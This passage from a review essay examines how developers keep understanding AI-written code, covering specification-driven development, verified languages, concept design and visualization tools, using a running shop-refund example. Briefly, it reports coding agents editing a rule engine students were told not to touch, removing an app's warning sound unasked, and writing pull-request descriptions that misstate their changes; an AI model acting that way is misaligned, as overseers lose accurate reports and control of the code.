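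*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that how often people use AI is a poor measure of comprehension debt. A learner who delegates a lot but tests and explains the results can have little debt, while one important component that nobody understands can create a great deal. An approval in a project's history is also ambiguous, because it looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the change or approved it without looking. Even reviews with comments may teach the author little. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of review comments contained suggestions without explanations.

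In the observations, students with an agent looked at the code less often, which is consistent with most of the experiments, where people who had AI write their code knew less about it afterwards. Both the observations and the experiments also suggest that habits matter. The student who rewrote the AI's code before using it resembles the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked only about concepts and scored nearly as well as those without AI. But neither the observations nor the experiments show whether better habits would prevent this loss of understanding. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

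If a company tests how well its engineers understand the code, Tavantzis and colleagues recommend using the scores only for whole teams, and only to decide where people need to share more knowledge. If a low score could count against an individual, engineers would have a good reason to hide what they don't understand.

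## Proposals for a layer above code that people can read and control

Programmers rarely read the machine code a compiler produces, because they trust the compiler. Some people think developers should treat agents' code the same way. Developers would read and change a layer above the code, such as a written specification, and leave the code to the agent.

### What a compiler lets people forget

Haldar calls abstraction "a license to forget". He thinks people need to understand only the layer that matters for the decision they are making, and he doesn't think this contradicts Naur. A theory of a program has to fit in somebody's head, which is possible only if they can ignore most of the details.

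Ignoring the details is safe only if the layer above them is dependable. A programming language with a good compiler meets three conditions:

- Its meaning is stable. A line of code means the same thing to everyone, this year and next, because the language has a definition.
- The translation is predictable. A compiler can arrange the machine code in many ways, but the finished program does what the source code calls for.
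- Failures make sense from above. If a programmer tries to multiply a customer's name by 0.95, the compiler points to that line, and the programmer can fix it without seeing any machine code.

An agent working from a plain-language prompt meets none of them fully. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates the problem with meaning using a request for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. The agent may also choose differently next time, so deleting the code and rerunning the prompt could produce a program that behaves differently. If the shop refunds too much, no line of the prompt is at fault, so somebody has to look in the code or ask another agent to.

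Haldar agrees that people usually can't yet throw away an agent's code, keep the specification and regenerate the program with confidence. He thinks they already can for some kinds of app, but he doesn't name them. Unlike the shop's billing, a small tool is a likely candidate if its user can see everything it does and little depends on it.

### Dijkstra's objection, and a reply

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written in the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that instructing computers in ordinary language would make life harder for people. The few simple rules of a formal notation exclude all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native tongue. Ordinary language feels natural, he wrote, because it is so easy to use for "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He thought that Greek mathematics had stalled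 because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

Computers now accept instructions in Dutch or English, but that doesn't answer Dijkstra's point about the people who write the instructions. A better answer is that people don't have to get a request right the first time, because the computer can ask questions. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report for the Computing Research Association, calls natural language "a lossy medium" for expressing intent and recommends developing models that question users about their unstated assumptions.

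Lahiri describes a research system called TiCoder that already does something similar. It generates several programs from one request, looks for inputs that give different results, and asks the user which result is right. For example, if someone wants the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, it discards every program that keeps duplicates. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on short problems, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

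Dijkstra could still claim to be partly right, because the dialogue works by turning each answer into a test, which is a formal statement that a machine can check. But the dialogue only raises questions where the candidate programs differ. If every candidate left out the shop's refunds, TiCoder would not generate a question about them.

### One discount rule in three forms

The shop's discount shows how much each kind of description settles.

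| Form | Wording | Some things it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Give regular customers 5% off from their tenth order on. | Whether the 5% comes before or after a coupon, whether cancelled orders count, what happens to refunds |
| Specification | From the tenth completed order on, subtract any coupon, take off 5%, then add tax. Round each item separately. Refund what the customer paid for the item. | How to divide a coupon among several items, whether a returned order still counts as completed |
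| Checkable property | The refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid for it. | Nearly everything else, including whether anyone gets a discount |

Suppose a customer's tenth order contains an €80 item and a €20 item, and the customer has a €10 coupon. Under the prompt, the total before tax could be €85.50 or €85, depending on which reduction comes first. The specification allows only €85.50. But if the customer returns the €80 item, the specification allows a refund of either €68.40, if the shop divides the coupon in proportion to price, or €71.25, if it divides the coupon equally.

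Both also satisfy the property, as would a shop that refused all refunds. The property is still useful because it catches the mistake in the old refund code, which ignores the 5%. A test might miss that mistake if it only covered a customer returning the €80 item, because the old code would then refund €72 or €75, which is less than the total the customer paid. A proof has to cover every case, including the one where the customer returns both items and the old code refunds €90.

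### Specifications from which agents write the code

In spec-driven development, a person describes what they want and an agent drafts a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. The person corrects these documents before the agent writes the code. GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and OpenSpec are tools for working this way.

*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) calls the strictest version "spec-as-source". People edit only the specification, and a tool regenerates the code after every change. Some engineers have long worked this way, for example when they generate parts of a web service from an OpenAPI description, or control software from Simulink models. Conventional generators translate these formal descriptions, so the process comes close to meeting the same conditions as a compiler, but it doesn't when an agent generates code from a specification in English.

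*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that teams should review specifications instead of code, and cites OpenAI's million-line product in support. The example doesn't fit well, because Lopopolo describes agents that keep editing the product's code, not a team that deletes it and rebuilds it from the documents.

Most teams that use specifications are much less strict. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, including eight who had built specification tools, and studied Reddit discussions and 266 active repositories. Most of the toolmakers wanted specifications to describe what the software does, not how it does it. Yet an estimated 78% of the specifications in the repositories contained implementation details, which go out of date when someone reorganizes the code, even if the software still behaves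 the same.

Most practitioners also reported that specifications and code had diverged. If the shop's specification sets the discount at 5% and the agent implements 6%, the code is wrong. If the owner later raises the discount to 6% and someone updates only the code, the specification is out of date. An automatic check can detect the mismatch in either case, but it can't determine which number is right.

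People can control code through a specification only if they read it, and most of the interviewed tool users read theirs only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read everything usually worked in organizations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In a few such teams, specifications also helped people in other roles follow the work. One product owner told a participant, "Now I see what my developers are doing".

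Most practitioners thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't tell whether the gains came from the specifications or from better models. One team on Reddit compared working with and without specifications. With them, the team used two to three times as many tokens, took about twice as long, and "couldn't prove it improved the code". Some of the benefit may come from writing the specification. One participant reads each draft asking "is that what I want?", and several said that writing a specification with an agent had made their own goals clearer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest testing this by having people write a specification but giving it to the agent only half the time.

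*Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the method in a course at Osaka Institute of Technology. Agents wrote reports, plans, code and reviews. Instructors told students to read all of it, and questioned them every week about the code they had submitted. Using agents increased the amount of code students added, but also tended to encourage them to carry on without fully understanding it. This is a warning for teams that expect the documents to teach people the code. The course isn't a fair test of spec-as-source, because the instructors assessed knowledge of the code, which spec-as-source is supposed to make unnecessary.

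### Types, tests and contracts

Software can check some descriptions. Bingmann (2026), in *Vibe Coding, QWERTY, and US Healthcare*, argues that developers' main job is now to build such guardrails for agents, and that something other than an AI has to enforce them. One of his examples is a data type with named fields that two parts of a program must both use. In the shop, the refund code could be written to accept only a "purchase" record with a field for the amount paid. If an agent wrote code that passed it a bare catalogue price, the compiler would report an error. OpenAI's enforced layers work on the same principle.

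A contract goes further and states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. Models can also write contracts. Lahiri reports that conditions written by models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some an older tool had missed.

But a contract can be wrong too, and only the user can judge whether it matches what they want. People are bad at this. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a model-written condition that its result should satisfy. The programmers judged 74% of the correct conditions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would give. They were equally confident in both cases.

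The mistakes were easy to skim over. One function in the paper checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. Its condition was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, so it would have missed two 5s. Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit, and bad explanations made people more confident than no explanation did. Older models wrote the conditions, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers would still have to catch the rest.

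Formal notation doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of logical rules would keep a player in a capture-the-flag game safe and let it finish its task. Participants were right 45% of the time. They too tended to say yes, which raised their accuracy on valid rules and lowered it on invalid ones.

### Proofs that leave the agent no choice

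Djinnlang, an experimental language from Harvard, is the closest thing to a compiler with a language model inside it. Programmers write only specifications (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026, *Djinnlang*). To get the largest number in a list, for example, a programmer states that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. An agent writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and a conventional program called Dafny checks the proof.

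Ordinary proofs leave gaps, as the refund property did. Djinnlang therefore also requires a proof that the specification allows only one answer. If pre(x) means that x is a valid input and q(x, o) means that output o satisfies the specification for x, the agent has to prove, for every x and every pair of outputs:

pre(x) and q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

Any two outputs that satisfy the specification must be the same. The agent must also prove that at least one such output exists, which exposes contradictions in the specification. A specification of the shop's refunds would fail the first requirement if it allowed both €68.40 and €71.25 for the same refund. Its author would have to decide how to divide the coupon before the shop could run the program.

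Henniger and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex specifications of 70 to 166 lines for a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and a small virtual machine. Both agents completed every proof. GPT 6 Astra also built Djinnlang's own translator from 4,088 lines of specification, and the process exposed four mistakes in the drafts.

Djinnlang meets the condition of stable meaning, and its translation is predictable in output but not in speed. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude Code's solver took 0.13 seconds and Codex's took 47.8. The three programs cost about $1,026 with Claude Code and $47 with Codex at list prices, including one attempt to make each program faster. Programmers can only partly understand failures from the layer above the code. If an agent can't find a proof, the programmer may see only a timeout and be unable to tell whether the specification is faulty, the proof is hard or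 the model is weak. This didn't happen in the experiments, but it could on a larger system.

The proof also can't show that the programmer asked for the right thing. If someone types 6% instead of 5%, Djinnlang will produce a verified 6% discount. *claimcheck* (2026) uses 182 small programs whose contracts deliberately don't match their descriptions, and all of them pass Dafny's checks. Even experts overlook such gaps. Lahiri gives a specification for finding the shared elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

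Djinnlang's specifications look like ordinary code so that people can skim them, but Henniger and colleagues admit that the resemblance can mislead. For instance, an "if" without an "else" leaves the result open when the condition is false, rather than meaning "otherwise do nothing". They didn't test how well people read the language.

### Concepts and the rules that connect them

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, wants to organize the code itself around what users see. In *What You See Is What It Does*, Meng and Jackson (2025) divide software into concepts and synchronizations. A concept is a unit that users would recognize, such as commenting or upvoting, with its own data and actions. Concepts never call one another. Synchronizations are short rules that connect them. When certain actions happen and certain conditions hold, a rule triggers other actions. For example, a rule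 could notify a user whenever someone comments on their post.

In simplified form, the shop's refund rule might look like this:

```
when   Refunding.approve (item)
where  Ordering.paidFor (item, amount)
then   Paying.refund (item, amount)
```

The shop's owner could probably read this and see that refunds depend on the amount paid. The system also logs every action with the rule that caused it, so someone investigating a wrong refund could start from the rule instead of searching the code.

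The rules have a precise meaning, and ordinary software runs them predictably. The code inside the concepts is less certain to work as intended, because a model writes it from partly informal descriptions. For example, if Ordering saved the catalogue price as the amount paid, the refund would be wrong even though the rule looked right.

Meng and Jackson tested the design on RealWorld, a standard blogging application that programmers use to compare web technologies. They built the server side by hand, then had a model generate it again. The model saw one concept at a time and almost always succeeded on the first try. When it added an unwanted reset feature to the password concept, they deleted the feature from the specification and regenerated the code, and the new code worked immediately.

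The synchronizations took several rounds. At one point, no rule stopped users from deleting other people's comments, and the standard tests didn't check for this. Even in a readable list, a missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one.

In *Making Software Meaningful*, Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) doubt that natural language alone will keep people in control. A user who asks for a feature and gets a working patch can't describe what the software now does any better than before. Concepts are meant to give people the vocabulary to describe it. In a course at MIT, students used the method for about 80 individual and 20 team projects, and many came to value modular design more.

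Some students let commercial agents edit their projects anyway. The agents sometimes changed the engine that runs the rules, which was easy to spot because students were supposed to change only concepts and synchronizations. Heavy users also lost control and understanding of their repositories, which Meng and colleagues call "agentic debt". These are teachers' impressions of their own method, without a comparison group or a comprehension test.

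An existing codebase would also have to be rebuilt around concepts. Jackson and Meng (2026) call the alternative "automate the mess" in their slides *challenges of AI-based software development*, but it may be the only practical option for a team with fifteen years of billing code.

### What anyone has shown about understanding

Nobody has shown that any of these proposals preserves people's understanding of a system over time. The evidence for correctness is strongest for proofs, but they cover only the properties that someone states. Tests and contracts also catch real errors. The evidence that plain-language specifications improve correctness is mainly practitioners' impressions. The evidence for concepts is that people and models can build working applications with them.

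TiCoder comes closest to helping developers understand code, since it made them better at judging it. But they can judge a short function without knowing a system well enough to plan its next feature. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a plan to test how well software engineers read the same five specifications in two formal languages they don't know, which would at least measure readability. In a more useful experiment, teams would maintain similar systems for several months, some working from code and others from one of these layers, and then predict what a change would do.

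### Reasons that no tool can check

Burns and colleagues are particularly worried about design rationale, the reasons behind the code. When a system is "generated rather than authored", they write, its rationale is entirely lost, and later teams inherit code that they can't maintain. This is expert judgement rather than a measurement, and "entirely" is too strong, because a team can save its prompts, plans and decisions, as OpenAI's engineers do.

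Saved documents may not contain reasons. Agarwal and colleagues found that in most archived records of changes, agents described what had changed but not why. Burns and colleagues recommend tools that record how a user's original wish became a specification and why people made each choice along the way, which would reduce what Storey calls intent debt. Agarwal and colleagues also propose that agents present alternative designs and record the rejected ones.

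A tool can store such reasons but can't check whether they still hold. The shop could write its rounding rule into a specification, enforce it with a contract and prove that the code follows it for every possible order. If the accountant then changed their mind over the phone, the code would still pass every check.

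## Visual and interactive tools for understanding code

A team that can't replace its code with something more readable can still try to make the existing code easier to understand. Some tools draw maps of the code, some explain each change, and others let people operate a small simulation. These tools don't change the code, so their mistakes can mislead people but can't break the program.

### Whether software has a picture

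In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks called software "invisible and unvisualizable" and contrasted it with a building. A floor plan is a smaller copy of a physical space, so an architect and a client can both see that a room has no door. Software has no shape to copy, so anyone who tries to draw it gets several overlapping networks, such as the order in which things happen, the flow of data and the dependencies between parts. Usually a person can't draw even one of these networks on paper without crossing lines.

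The shop's old refund code never calls the invoice code, so a map of calls has no line between them. A map of data would connect them, because both use the catalogue price. Someone who looked only at the map of calls could reasonably conclude that a new discount won't affect refunds.

One reply to Brooks is that a view can answer one question, and people can switch views when their question changes, so nobody needs a single picture of everything. That works if they know what to ask. The shop's developer would ask where else the code uses the catalogue price, but a newcomer might not.

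### Experiments from before coding agents

Researchers were testing whether visualizations help people understand software long before agents wrote much code. Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen gave one group a code editor and another group the same editor plus Extravis, which draws the calls a program makes as it runs. Over eight tasks, the group with Extravis took 22% less time and scored 43% higher for correctness.

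CodeCity draws a program as a city, with a building for each class and a district for each group of related classes. In an experiment in *Enabling Visual Design Verification Analytics* (2018), people using CodeCity scored 24% higher and finished 12% faster than people using a code editor and a spreadsheet. The advantage appeared only on tasks that needed an overview of the whole program, not on tasks about details. The researchers excluded one task from the analysis, in which people had to find the classes with the longest methods on average. Nearly everyone using CodeCity failed that task because it required customizing the tool, while most people in the other group solved it.

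Later experiments had similar results. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024) cites one in which 42 people explored two large Java projects. They were more accurate with city views than with the code editor, with or without a virtual-reality headset, but they were faster only with the headset. In *Comparing Trace Visualizations* (Fittkau, Finke and colleagues, 2015), participants gave more correct answers with ExplorViz, a newer tool, than with Extravis, so the design of the visualization matters too.

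A picture can be useful even if it shows only part of the program. *Wandercode* (2024) describes a small graph of the methods that call the current one and the methods it calls. People needed far less time with the graph than with another tool, and all but one preferred the graph.

These results support the reply to Brooks, at least for people finding their way around a program. But the participants had the pictures in front of them during the tasks, so the experiments don't show how much they would still know about the program a month later.

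### Maps of a codebase

Noodles is an open-source tool from unslop.xyz, a group of three graduate students, who introduce it with the line "Your codebase was probably AI-generated." They first had a language model draw its diagrams, but they explain in Heavybit's *How Visualization Helps Unblock the AI Coding Bottleneck* that "the output was different every time". That made it hard to follow what had changed.

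An ordinary program now parses the code and records which functions call which, so the same code always produces the same connections. A model writes descriptions and groups the functions into larger boxes, each of which is an entry point, a process or an output. In the shop, these could be the checkout page, the price calculation and the invoice.

In *Windsurf Codemaps* (2025), Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a tool that starts instead with what the developer is trying to do or find out. The developer types this in, and a model collects the relevant pieces of code and arranges them in groups. The developer can view the result as a list or a drawing, click any item to jump to the code, and open a longer explanation of why the pieces belong together. Cognition found the tool particularly effective for tracing data through a system and for debugging logins and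 security.

This is close to the idea of one view per question. Each codemap is a snapshot, so it can be out of date after an agent's next change. The company promises in its announcement that giving an agent a codemap will "dramatically improve" the agent's performance, but admits that it hasn't yet benchmarked how much its own agents would gain. It doesn't report a test with people either.

Cognition's DeepWiki generates written documentation from a repository. Cognition says it documents individual symbols, such as functions, while Codemaps show how they work together and in what order they run. A competing system, *CodeWiki* (2025), also generates architecture diagrams and examples of use. It scored 68.79% for quality on its makers' own benchmark and beat DeepWiki by an average of 4.73%. Because agents graded the documents against a list of criteria, a high score doesn't show that people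 who read them can work on the code any better.

### Diagrams of a change

GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically, which has little to do with how the code works. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) orders the changed functions by their calls to one another. It starts with a changed function that no other changed function calls, then shows the changed functions it calls, then the ones those call, and so on. A reviewer can read the code in that order even if it is spread across several files.

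To see how often this would help, the researchers analyzed 9,310 pull requests from 77 popular Python projects. Of the 7,490 that changed any functions, about 40% had calls connecting more than half of the changed functions. In a typical pull request, calls connected only 30% of them. In 15 well-connected examples, a reviewer needed to read 110 functions to understand other functions, and 58 of those 110 were in a different file from the function they helped explain.

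Seven developers then reviewed one pull request with CG-Diff and one on GitHub. Several used CG-Diff as a table of contents and clicked straight to the functions they wanted. On GitHub, they scrolled and searched, and one gave up without finding a function. But the developers' summaries of the changes and suggestions for splitting them up were comparable with both tools. These results suggest that CG-Diff made the code easier to navigate, but they don't show that anyone understood it better.

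CG-Diff shows only code that has changed. If an agent adds the shop's discount but doesn't update the refund code, the diagram won't include the refund code. A map of the whole system with the changes marked gives a reviewer a chance to notice the omission.

In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of this kind. After each change, the developer's coding agent produces a new map of the codebase, and Rasoi colours the parts that are new, modified or removed. The developer can start with the whole system and its outside services, then zoom in on the main parts and their components.

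Twelve developers, nine of them students, used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust. After seeing a "-1" on the map, the developer discovered that the agent had also removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to split a large program into modules, but saw no new boxes on the map and found that the code was broken when they ran it.

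Each developer expected something that the map contradicted. In the shop, someone who knows that discounts affect refunds would notice that the refunds box hadn't changed colour, but someone who doesn't would see a tidy change to invoices and approve it.

Ten of the twelve participants agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, while only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. Those two results are a sensible combination for a reviewer, but Sahni and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test whether the participants' confidence was justified.

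The developers also wanted different pictures of their code. One was moving a system from one database service to another and needed to see every function that still used the old service. A physicist wanted to trace how changing one part of a simulation would affect later calculations. More detail everywhere wouldn't have helped either of them, as the reply to Brooks would predict.

### Explanations in reading order, with a quiz

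Litt, who thinks people need to understand code in order to take part in steering a project, uses a set of saved agent instructions called explain-diff. It turns a change into a short illustrated lesson. In his example, an agent had changed a game about drawing zen gardens from a view straight down to a tilted one. The lesson goes through the change in this order:

1. It explains the game engine and its coordinates, because a reader can't follow a change without knowing what was there before.
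2. It gives the purpose, which is to make a flat drawing look three-dimensional, before showing any code.
3. It lets the reader drag rocks around a small garden and watch how their coordinates and drawing order change.
4. It presents the diff as prose, with the pieces of code in an order that makes sense to a learner.
5. It ends with five questions about the change.

Litt still reads the ordinary diff, but only after the lesson. Other reviewers would probably welcome the new order too. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), reviewers asked 489 times for files to be ordered by dependency and 20 times for them to be ordered by the size of the change.

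Litt says he got the idea for the quiz after an embarrassing moment when a colleague asked a basic question about a pull request he had sent her. He believed he understood the code, but he couldn't answer. He now makes sure he can pass the quiz before he sends code to others or approves theirs. He reports that it regularly finds gaps in his understanding that he would have missed. It also slows him down, which he wants, because an agent can otherwise work faster than he can learn.

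The agent writes both the explanation and the questions. A good question for the shop would be how much a customer gets back for returning an €80 item bought at 5% off. An agent that overlooked refunds is unlikely to include it, so the developer could get full marks and still approve the mistake. A second agent that had seen only the code might write better questions.

Passing also shows only what someone remembers a few minutes after reading. Litt borrowed the idea from Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen's online essay about quantum computing, whose readers get email reminders to answer the questions again, but his own rule requires passing only once. A team could repeat a few questions a month later, though the code may have changed by then.

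### Simulations that a person can operate

Litt also has agents build what he calls micro-worlds, small environments where he can try things out. One came from writing an interpreter for Prolog, a language in which a program consists of logical rules and the computer searches for answers that satisfy them. Written explanations of how this works had seemed complicated to him. He had Claude build a debugger with a timeline he could drag back and forth. At each step, the debugger showed the rule being applied and the current state of the search, and he could leave himself notes.

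The debugger helped him fix particular bugs, and he also learned how the interpreter behaved around them. He would not have learned this if he had asked Claude for the fixes.

Litt's other example is moving his personal website to a new framework. Claude wrote a script that seemed to work, but Litt didn't know the framework, so he could say little more than that the result looked about right. He then asked for something like a video game in which he could do the move himself, with the old site on the left and the new one on the right. Each time he clicked a button, the next few commands ran, files moved, and another part of the new site appeared. He says he ended up understanding the site about as well as if he had moved it by hand, in much less time.

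He may be right, but he didn't test himself, and clicking "Next" requires no decisions. The debugger is more promising because he had to guess what was wrong and then check his guess. Shen and Tamkin's engineers probably learned from their errors in the same way.

The shop's owner could have a page for placing pretend orders, adding coupons and returning items. If the page runs the shop's real code, an owner who returns a discounted item will see that the refund is more than the customer paid. But if an agent writes a simplified copy of the pricing rules for the page, the copy might calculate the refund correctly, and the owner would wrongly conclude that the real code does too.

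### Sixteen developers, half of them with a map

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison. Its tool adds a map to an ordinary chat with a coding agent. A model divides the project into at most eight boxes by what the software does, not how its files are arranged, and labels the arrows between them with words such as "feeds into". A box blinks while the agent works on that part of the project and stays highlighted after the agent changes it. The developer can open a box for details or use it to request a change.

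The researchers randomly assigned eight developers to use the map and eight to use the same program without it. The developers had a median of five and a half years' programming experience. With the agent's help, they each made three changes to a Python tool that converts formatted text into web pages. Each change built on the previous one and had a 15-minute limit. They then answered nine questions about the project.

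| Median result | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the features they had built (16 points) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| All points for relationships between components (18 points) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| All points for exact places in the code (5 points) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Minutes for the first change | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Minutes for the second change | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Minutes for the third change | 9.6 | 11.9 |

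Overall, the two groups understood what they had built about equally well, and neither understood much of it. But people with the map earned more of their points by explaining how parts fit together, while people without it earned more of theirs by saying where things were. If this difference is real, the map helps with the harder kind of knowledge, since developers can search for a location they've forgotten.

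Map users tended to score higher for relationships, but the map may have made no difference. If one person is picked at random from each group, the map user's chance of having the higher score is 45 percentage points greater than the other person's. The plausible range for this figure is minus 15 to plus 81, which includes zero.

During the test, participants could still look at their version of the tool but couldn't give the agent new instructions. The map showed labelled arrows between components, while chat users had only the files and the conversation. Each group did better on the kind of question its screen made easier to answer. The scores may therefore reflect what people could look up rather than what they had learned.

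The difference in pace is statistically clearer. Everyone without the map took longer on the later changes than on the first, by a median of four and a half minutes, while people with the map hardly slowed down. Chou and colleagues think the map helped people carry what they knew from one change to the next. But they hadn't planned this comparison, and they looked at many measures. All 48 attempts passed the tests, and people in both groups described pasting the task description straight into the agent, so some of the time may have depended on the agent rather than on people's understanding.

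Participants mostly just looked at the map, and they made 43 of their 47 requests to the agent through the chat. All eight participants admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. The map showed where the agent was working, but they still wanted diffs and independent tests to check whether the work was right.

### Wrong explanations, crowded maps and false confidence

A map generated by a parser lacks only what the parser can't detect, but a model can leave out a connection or make one up. Vibe-GUIDE and Rasoi both rely on models for their maps. In Rasoi, the agent that changed the code also describes the result, so if it misread the change, it may repeat the error in the map. Vibe-GUIDE may label a project differently the next time someone opens it, which makes the map harder to remember.

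Written explanations can be wrong too. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that seriously disagreed with the code. Some understated how much had changed, and others described changes that weren't there. A reviewer who reads ten a day would see one about every six working days. Newer agents may do better. Comparing descriptions with the diff catches only statements that conflict with it. If an agent wrongly attributed the shop's rounding to tax rules, the comparison would miss the error because nothing in the code contradicts it.

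In an earlier study that Gyawali and colleagues cite, developers found a graph of changed classes and methods helpful for medium-sized changes but harder to read for large ones. CG-Diff splits its graph into smaller pieces, but a function can then appear in several of them. One participant couldn't tell whether the repetition came from the code or from the display.

Vibe-GUIDE limits the number of boxes, so each box contains more when the project is larger. On a map with eight boxes, the shop's invoices and refunds could easily share a box called "Billing". The map would be easy to read, but it would not show that the connection between invoices and refunds is missing.

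A clear picture can also make people think they understand more than they do, much as bad explanations did in the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues. The developers who tried Rasoi reported greater confidence, and Litt felt confident before his colleague asked her question. Reviewers say they guard against this. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) placed more importance on their own reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving an agent's pull request. They may act differently when they face a long queue of pull requests, given how readily Vibe-GUIDE's users accepted changes.

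Understanding takes time even when the explanation is good. The makers of Noodles told Heavybit that hardly anyone working with AI regularly stops to think about what is happening. They want to move faster too, and are designing their next project around that problem.

### What a convincing test would measure

A convincing test would have developers maintain the same codebase with the same agent for several weeks. Some would get ordinary diffs, some the agent's written summaries, and others a map, a quiz or a simulation. The group with summaries is needed to tell whether visual and interactive tools work better than written explanations. Chou and colleagues would also choose tasks that people can't hand to the agent in one message.

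The main measure should be what people do with their understanding. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* planted bugs in finished code, which favours people who remember the original. Reviewing a pull request that adds a discount and passes every test but leaves refunds wrong would be closer to supervising an agent. Researchers would record who rejects it, how long that takes and how confident each participant is. They could also put a false statement in some of the explanations and see who notices.

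Developers would then predict the effect of a change, once with the tool and once without it. Comparing the predictions would show whether they had learned the system or only how to look things up. Looking things up may be enough for much of the work, but probably not for deciding a project's direction. To test that, developers could plan a new feature, and people who know the system well could judge the plans without knowing which tool each developer had used.

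The groups would have to be larger. With eight people in each, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size is at least about 1.5, almost twice the 0.8 that researchers usually call large. Detecting an effect size of 0.8 would take about 26 people per group, and detecting a smaller but still worthwhile benefit would take more.
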